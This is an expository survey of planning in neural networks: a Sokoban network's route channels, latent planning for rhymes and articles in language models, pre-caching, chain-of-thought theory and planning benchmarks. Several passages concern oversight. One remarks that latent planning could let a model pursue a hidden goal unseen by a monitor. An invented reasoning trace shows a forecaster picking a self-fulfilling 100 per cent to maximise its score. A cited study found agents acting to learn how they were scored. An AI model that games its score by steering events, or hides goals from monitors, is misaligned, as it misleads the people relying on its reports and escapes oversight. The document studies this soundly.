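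The trained network also takes extra time on its own, sometimes walking in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Each step loses 0.1 points, but finishing a level earns 10, so a few extra steps are worthwhile if they prevent a push that makes the level unsolvable. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level.

Taufeeque and colleagues give several reasons to think that most of the circles are not accidents. At the start of a circle, the network's plan is worse than at comparable moments elsewhere, and it then improves about 60 per cent faster. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers also retrained the network with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. It then waited more often and circled less, while the combined number of waiting and circling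 steps stayed roughly constant.

They nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan or held complete alternative plans at once. The thinking time a level required also didn't correlate with the number of positions a standard search algorithm would examine. Plans did change over time, but a network can revise one plan step by step without choosing among several.

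### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain much of this from the network's weights. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent future movement. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels represent moves that are due soon and others represent later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

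To test this reading, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

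1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets as the beginnings of routes.
2. Small sets of weights that connect neighbouring squares, the plan-extension kernels, lengthen each route one square at a time. They work forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
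3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the channels. The kernels spread these back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow. This is a form of backtracking.
4. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

This is closer to search than anything researchers have demonstrated in Leela, because the network forms alternatives and eliminates some of them. But it eliminates pieces of routes, based on whether they are obstructed and how strongly they are activated. That could explain why Bush and colleagues saw a search while the 2024 study found no value assigned to each complete plan.

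The procedure also depends on repetition, because the route grows one square at a time and longer routes need more rounds. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the plan-extension weights by 1.4 to keep long routes stable, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids.

A network can represent a plan without recurrence. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a ResNet, a feedforward network, trained on Sokoban represented a plan that affected its actions. But a feedforward network that sees only the current position gains nothing by walking in a circle, because it computes the same activations when it returns to the same position.

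## Planning found inside language models before they write

Probes can often predict tokens that a language model has yet to write, but this doesn't show that the model plans. Suppose a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could easily predict that the model will write 12 three numbers later, although the model only adds two each time.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this kind of example to argue for a stricter test. On their definition, a language model engages in latent planning if its activations contain a representation of a later word or concept that has two effects:

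- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to write that word, at least two tokens later.
- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write words beforehand that make the later word fit.

A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin before it writes "is". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model has planned forward. It probably hasn't planned backward, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

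Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a probing experiment by Dong and colleagues, who had treated successful probing as evidence of planning. The models read the first sentence of a story and continued it with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe predicted which of four animals would appear from the activations at the prompt's last token, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The animal from the other prompt appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the original animal usually remained. The wording before the animal wasn't specific to it either, since a phrase like "a small, curious" suits many other animals as well as it suits a fox.

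### The article before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of both conditions because it depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave models 458 definitions to complete, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", each after one completed example. To answer "accountant", a model has to write "an" first. Only 105 of the definitions required "an".

All five Qwen-3 models tested, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, chose "a" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, but a model can do that by always writing the more common article. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote it in some of the right places, and the model with 14 billion wrote it in more than 80 per cent of them.

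Small models can fail to plan for a later word even when they can work out what it is. In a similar task, a model read that there were 5 dogs and that 4 of them had left, and had to finish a sentence saying how many remained. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could calculate the number but didn't use it to choose "is" over "are".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans inside the models using *transcoders*. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the output of one part of a layer from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature responds to a single concept, so researchers can label it from the texts that activate it most. When the 14-billion-parameter model reached "is" in the example, features for accountants were already active, and they activated other features that promoted "an".

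The researchers then intervened on the planning features. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect where the right answer was "a", which suggests that the models write "a" by default and need the plan only to write "an".

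Amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. When these models failed to write "an" where it was needed, they had far fewer planning features active than when they got it right. They seem to have a mechanism for choosing an article to fit a planned noun, but often don't form a strong enough plan to use it.

One of two simpler explanations is that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, without an intermediate step that determines the article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding every other feature fixed. The effects were much weaker, and amplification did harm as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

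The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible in the dogs example, where the model has to choose "is" because the number after it will be 1, and planning features affected that choice too.

The results were weaker in Spanish, where models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features of two sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52 per cent of cases, but the researchers had only ten sentences.

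In the English examples, the model looks ahead a very short distance, representing the upcoming noun and using it to choose the article within a single forward pass.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet allows a longer plan. A model could choose the rhyme before it starts the second line, or write most of the line and then look for a word that rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

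Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme and ended the line with "habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". The plan therefore met both conditions.

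The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, and often wrote the line to lead up to it. After a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The word fit less well in a poem about a chatbot, where the model described a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

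Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their transcoder missed the planned words in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They chose their case studies from prompts where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. Finding "rabbit" and "habit" active together isn't enough to show a search, and the same is true of the two lines of play in Leela.

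Qwen-3 seems to write couplets differently. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels were enough. But the models did little planning when they started the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound to rhyme with. When the researchers activated these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

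Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which counts as forward planning. Many of the words leading up to the rhyme also changed. To test whether these words prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely.

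They did find some planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with such features in ordinary children's stories sometimes produced phrases like "had a recurring dream", where the earlier words suit the planned one. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the steered texts contained the planned word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent.

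The contrast with Claude might reflect differences between the models or between the studies. Lindsey and colleagues used a different kind of transcoder and described their best examples in detail, while Hanna and Ameisen measured average performance over many couplets.

### A simpler test on 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of planning in much smaller models, using a method that needs no transcoder. They averaged a model's activations over many lines that end in one rhyme, such as "-ick", and over many that end in another, such as "-ain". They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the activations at one token at the end of a first line. Most of the 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

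To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the second reads "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the words before "trick" prepare for the rhyme, the model should be more likely to choose a word ending in "-ick" even without seeing "brick". Every model chose words that fit the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written by a model steered toward a new rhyme, the models chose words that fit the new rhyme at similar rates.

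The method also worked for answers to questions. For example, steering the model towards "heart" instead of "eye" at the end of a question shifted the article from "an" to "a" before the model wrote the noun. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they studied and exists in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

This result may be consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's because the two tests had different standards. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the rhyme could only come from the words of the second, and they counted any rise above chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering still supplied the new rhyme while the model completed the line, so the earlier words had less to add. The first test could therefore detect a weak tendency to prepare for a rhyme that the second would miss.

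The evidence for forward planning has a different weakness. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line will change the rhyme whether or not the model chose it in advance, because a model that chooses a rhyme only when it needs one must still attend to that word. The newline token is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound to rhyme with.

### Information that the model stores but doesn't use

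Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, a distance at which probes on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

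They then used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". If the model had stored its rhyme at the patched token, a second line that should rhyme with "fright" would rhyme with "fear" instead. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at that token.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
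|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. In the other large models, probes could read it there, but changing it had almost no effect. These models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, which is consistent with improvising. The information may have reached the newline simply because that token attends strongly to the word before it.

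In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the newline partway through the network. Patching the last word in a single layer works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, while patching the newline becomes effective and peaks at 63 per cent in layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of this transfer. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied from the last word to the newline, 57 per cent of second lines used the new rhyme.

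Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts in these experiments, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They found the same pattern in the three largest models when they steered on a larger set of lines. Maar and colleagues likewise found a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B and an older model, Gemma 2 9B. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either.

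Ma and Rui measured the final rhyme, but not whether the earlier words prepared for it. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence on that point. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line while the model writes the second. After a line ending in "brick", the model normally wrote "enduring every trick", but with steering it wrote "enduring sun and rain". The researchers ran the model without steering but gave those two heads the activations they would have had with it. In four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the first word where the two versions differed.

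### Preparing for later words, or leaving useful information behind

These experiments show that later passes can use what earlier ones stored, but they don't explain why training produced this. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that doesn't help it predict the next token because it will help with a later prediction. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones, so the model prepares for later predictions without making its next-token prediction worse.

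Training can reward pre-caching because later tokens read the activations of earlier ones. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at token j and θᵢ for the copy of the weights that the model uses at token i. The gradient that training follows is the sum of

∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

over all pairs with i ≤ j. The terms with i = j improve the prediction at the current token. The terms with i < j change what the model computes at an earlier token so that it predicts a later one better. Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* models by leaving out the terms with i < j. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough.

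One experiment trained a small transformer on a task that rewards preparation. At each step, the transformer reads a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but at some steps it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing all ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network. It's easier to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it, even though the current output doesn't need it.

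The ordinary model learned to do this even when only 1 per cent of steps required the sum, so that about 90 per cent of the stored sines were never needed. Its loss, scaled by how often the sum was required, was 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

Preparation mattered much less on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The ordinary version had an average loss of 3.28, and the myopic version had 3.40. A third version that couldn't read anything from earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but soon fell behind.

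Wu and colleagues conclude that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs, meaning that the features they compute to predict the next token also help predict later ones. They also fine-tuned Pythia models with ordinary training and with myopic training, which does not adjust earlier computation to improve later predictions. The performance gap between the two versions widened as the models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pre-caching, or computing information specifically for later tokens, may therefore matter more in the larger models that later studies examined.

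The later experiments don't show which explanation is right, because latent planning and pre-caching are different. A feature for "accountant" helps the model predict "an", the very next token, so myopic training would reward it too. The feature can therefore be part of a latent plan and still be a breadcrumb. Attending back to "fright" when producing a rhyme also fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis, because the model had to represent that word anyway.

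The representations of "rabbit" at the newline in Claude and of the rhyme at the newline in Gemma-3-27B are better candidates for pre-caching. The next token there is the first word of a new line, which usually depends little on how the line will end. To confirm pre-caching, researchers would need to show that the same representation is absent or much weaker under myopic training.

A model trained on existing text can pre-cache without choosing its words to make later ones easier to predict, because the words in that text are already fixed. The gradient passes back through the activations at earlier tokens but not through a choice of words. The model learns to write "an" before "accountant" because people do, and training gives it no extra reward for making the next word easier to predict. Pre-caching is therefore compatible with Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that a predictor doesn't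 choose early outputs for the sake of later ones.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, since the training text supplies "an" even if the model fails to predict it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text may encourage more planning, because the model has to continue from the words it has already written.

### Plans that end in a word

The goal in all of these experiments is a piece of the model's own text, such as a noun, a number or a rhyme, which the model anticipates and sometimes writes towards. Hanna and Ameisen point out that stronger latent planning could let a model pursue a hidden goal without writing anything that would alert a monitor. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, and their tasks didn't test whether the models represented the effects of their words on anyone.

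A language model writing the newspaper's bank forecast could plan in the same limited way. It might represent "90 per cent" before starting the sentence, then write "a run is very likely, with a probability of" to lead up to that figure. This would satisfy both conditions for latent planning, even if the model had taken the number from the bank's accounts and never represented the depositors who would read the forecast.

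## Models that reason at length before they answer

A language model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a calculation with more steps than it has layers. Suppose it has to find a forecast for the bank that will still be accurate once depositors have read it. In one pass, a network would need layers for every round of depositors' reactions. A model that writes can reuse the same layers:

1. It reads the question and the bank's accounts, and writes "50".
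2. The next passes read "50", work out the reaction and write "47.6".
3. Later passes read "47.6" and write "44.6".
4. The model continues until the number settles at 10, and gives that as its answer.

The weights stay the same from round to round, but the input now contains the latest result. The text acts as memory, and the number of steps depends on how much the model writes. The model can also use attention to retrieve information from the accounts or a figure it wrote a thousand tokens earlier. Mistakes stay in the text, and later rounds will build on a wrong number unless the model corrects it.

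### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. If a transformer writes t(n) tokens before it answers an input of length n, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

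CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve by writing t(n) tokens before it answers, where n is the length of the input. The set includes every problem that a Turing machine can solve in roughly t(n) steps, so each written token lets the model do at least about one step of computation. Every problem in the set can be solved with roughly t(n) + log n memory, so apart from the input, the model's usable memory is roughly the text it has written.

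In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks up the most recent token that records a symbol written there, so it doesn't need a copy of the whole tape.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
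|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| In proportion to n | Also anything a finite-state machine can solve, such as tracking rearrangements of five objects |
| In proportion to n² | Also whether any route leads from one point of a network to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

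*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result by Li and colleagues, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve serial problems if it writes out the steps. Without written steps, larger problems would need more layers.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, and they note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

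### A forecast chosen in writing

In the example above, the model looks for a forecast that will be accurate, but it could use the same method to compare forecasts by score. Suppose the newspaper tells the model that the quadratic rule will grade its forecast. The model might then write the following (the trace is invented):

> The accounts alone suggest about a 50 per cent chance of a run, but depositors will read my answer. If I say 50, a few of them will relax and the chance falls to 47.6, which gives an expected score of 0.75. If I say 10, people stay calm, the chance is 10 and the score is 0.91. If I say 90, people queue, the chance is 90 and the score is 0.91 again. If I say 100, the chance is 94.6 and the score is 0.946. That is the highest score so far, so I'll answer 100.

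Here the model carries out its search in the text it writes. Each evaluation takes a modest number of passes, and the text stores the scores until the model compares them. A feedforward predictor could print 100 without comparing any scores.

The estimates in the trace don't determine which forecast the model will report. A model that aimed to be accurate could report either 10 or 90, while one that aimed to save the bank would report 10 or advise the newspaper to wait until the central bank makes a statement.

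### What rewarding results adds to imitation

A model trained only to predict human text learns to reason roughly the way people do in their writing. If people check their answers in a tenth of written solutions, the model will learn to check about a tenth of the time, even if checking would nearly always help.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards the final answer instead. In a simple version, developers have the model attempt many problems, then train it on the attempts that reached the right answer. Suppose the model checks its work in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and that attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time with a check and 40 per cent without one. Then 60 of the attempts with a check succeed, as do 360 of the other 900, so checks appear in 60 of the 420 successful attempts, or 14 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of checking by 1.5, and after ten rounds the model checks its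 work in more than 85 per cent of its attempts.

Training reinforces any strategy that helps the model reach the objective, even one that rarely appears in human text. These strategies include splitting a problem into parts, abandoning an approach that isn't working and comparing several candidates. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed in 2025 as an open model, trained with rewards that a program can check automatically, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

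It is less clear whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, giving both the same total number of tokens so the ordinary models could make more attempts. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the ordinary models were about as likely to find the right answer at least once. They fell behind on a 2024 mathematics competition and further behind on the 2025 one. This may be because the newer problems needed more reasoning, or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data. The reasoning models also did better on medium-difficulty puzzles that the researchers generated themselves.

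Making a forecaster's existing strategy reliable could matter as much as creating a new one. A model that seldom influences a bank because it compares forecasts by score in only one attempt out of a hundred could do so regularly if it made that comparison in nearly every attempt. Training on resolved questions can reward reasoning about how to get a good score, even though it doesn't reward influence over events. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents in one test seemed to have acted largely to learn how they were scored, which is evidence that current systems reason about their objective.

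### Hidden loops

Developers can also give a network more steps without having it write anything. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, much as the Sokoban network does before each move. Developers can choose the number of repetitions when they run a recurrent-depth model. In both designs, the intermediate results stay in the activations, where people can't read them as text.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a network to use such a loop to look ahead. They illustrate the idea with a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3, but a later cell can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1. An ordinary language model has to choose a number for the first cell before it writes anything about the later one.

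With this method, the network takes its final activations at the end of the question and adds them to the input as if they were another token. It then runs again, adds the new activations, and repeats this a set number of times before writing the first cell of the solution. During training, each added state has to predict a different upcoming token of the solution. Information can pass between any two of these states, so information about a later cell can change the prediction for the first.

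| Task | Ordinary training | Blank tokens added | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which point a graph leads to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

All of these networks had only two layers, but adding layers to an ordinary network didn't give the same gain. An ordinary network with 32 layers solved 80 per cent of the small Sudokus, compared with 89 per cent for the two-layer network with 15 loops, which uses about as much computation. Looping also helped when the network wasn't trained to predict upcoming tokens, but less, so both the extra steps and the training in look-ahead seem to matter.

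Noci and colleagues also decoded the state for the first cell after each step. The probabilities for that cell started out spread over several digits and gradually concentrated on the right one. The network may be keeping several candidates open, but this doesn't show that it evaluates complete solutions. When the researchers added the method to two language models trained on ordinary text, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results were mixed and no better overall than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

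### Search by an outside program

A program outside the model can also run the search. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) describes LLM-Modulo systems, in which a language model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it. If the plan fails, the model tries again, and the system returns only plans that pass. This approach had solved 82 per cent of a set of block-stacking problems before reasoning models existed.

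The newspaper could build its score-maximising forecaster in the same way, with a short program that queries a predictor about every whole number from 0 to 100 and prints the one with the highest expected score. The predictor could give its best estimate for each of the 101 queries without optimising for the score, and the whole system would still print 100.

The preference for a high score is then in code that a programmer can replace, as in a chess engine. In a model that reasons in text, the preference comes from the weights and the instructions. The trace may reveal the preference, but developers can't remove it by deleting a sentence from the trace, and a hidden loop produces no trace.

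### Planning tests before and after reasoning models

Early tests supported the view that language models couldn't plan. PlanBench, a benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues developed in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems, in which a model has to rearrange stacks of three to five blocks, one block at a time. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words.

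By September 2024, the best ordinary model that Valmeekam and colleagues tested solved 62.6 per cent of the Blocksworld problems, and none reached 5 per cent on the disguised version. The newly released o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, but only 23.6 per cent of longer problems that needed at least 20 moves. It recognised only 27 of 100 impossible problems, and gave a full plan for 54.

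Newer models have surpassed these results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems across eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. They later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, to the models they tested. For comparison, they ran classical planners, which search through sequences of actions, for up to 30 minutes per problem. They also replaced all names with random strings, which does not affect a classical planner.

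| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that training, because the two models also differ in other ways. None of the language models could use tools, so no outside search program helped them.

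Gemini's memory of familiar puzzles explains only part of its success with random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones. Its reasoning was also longer with random names, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens.

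Classical planners still did better than Gemini in several domains. In one about planetary rovers, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 problems and Gemini solved 16. Classical planners also typically need only seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips. They remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which the test did not require because it accepted any valid plan.

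Models differ in how much outside help they need to plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent on four PlanBench tasks, with or without a pipeline built around a formal planning language. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the tasks and more than 90 per cent in the fourth when it used the pipeline, but did much worse without it.

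Meaningful names can still matter a great deal on short problems. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems, and a language model's success rate fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions broke the rules or were badly formed. The drop shows that the model did not work from the rules alone.

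### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues argued that reasoning models had a more fundamental limit. They tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

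Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks (255 moves) for the Tower of Hanoi. Close to that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were flawed. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models were marked wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short even when they know the method. Several models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though Lawsen said he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

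Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, and answered that length limits couldn't explain the remaining failures. Models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 on the eight-disk tower, and they failed a three-pair river crossing that takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found some support for both sides. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to avoid long answers, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. It reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest solvable cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

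A model can also have the right plan but carry it out incorrectly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that if a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it would finish the 255 moves for eight disks about 8 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, about 77 per cent of the time. A model that made one wrong move in 40 would make its first error around move 40 on average and almost never finish, which is close to what Shojaee and colleagues observed.

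Random slips don't explain all of the failures. If the error rate were constant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have made its first mistake at about the same move with 10 disks as with 12, but it made it after move 100 with 10 disks and before move 50 with 12. Failures on the short river crossings are also better evidence of weak planning, since errors have little room to build up. Both findings concern models from early 2025. GPT-5 has since produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a larger system, built around language models, that completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

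### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model could also reach its answer in a single pass and then write reasoning that merely leads up to it. It can't do this when the task needs more sequential steps than the model can do in one pass, because something in the text then has to carry the intermediate results.

Sinha and colleagues tested such a task by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking for the total of a sequence of those words. The models already had the plan and the facts, and only had to look up each number and add it. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. R1 had also received extra training, so the comparison with V3 doesn't measure the effect of the written reasoning alone. But a difference this large would be hard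 to explain if the written reasoning played no part in the calculation.

Much of the reasoning text may be unnecessary on easy tasks. Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on the simplest puzzles. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles that they still solved, they usually found the right solution late, after several failed attempts, which is consistent with their needing the text to find it.

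Another test is to change what the model has written. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers. Models that answered without reasoning then made more new mistakes, so their own text clearly influenced them. Reasoning models were not affected in this way. The experiment changed only the earlier answers and not the reasoning itself, so it doesn't show that these models ignore their reasoning.

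Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may leave out some of what determined the answer. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier work that found discrepancies between models' reasoning and their final answers. For example, a trace can include every intermediate number in a calculation but omit why the model preferred one result to another.

A model might estimate the chance of a run on the bank from the accounts in one pass and add the sentences about depositors afterwards. It is more likely to need the written trace to compare the scores of several forecasts. Researchers could test this by editing the trace so that a forecast of 100 leads to a 60 per cent chance of a run and a score of 0.60. If the model relies on the comparison, it should answer 10 or 90. If it still answers 100, the written comparison probably didn't determine its forecast.

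## Which theoretical results apply to which kind of model

The crowdfunding website could get its forecast from a network trained on past campaigns, a network trained on its own live scores, a language model that reasons before forecasting, or a program that searches over forecasts using a predictor. In the earlier example, the honest forecast is 0.70, but a forecast of 0.80 gets the highest expected score under the quadratic rule. With that forecast, the campaign succeeds 72.5 per cent of the time. The table compares the four systems with the predictor that Oesterheld and colleagues assume.

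| | Network trained on past data | Same network trained on live scores | Language model that reasons first | Predictor inside a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has beliefs apart from its report | Not required | Not required | Can write them down | Yes, the predictor's estimates |
| Knows how readers react (f) | Not required | Not required | Perhaps, from what it knows about people | Only if the predictor does |
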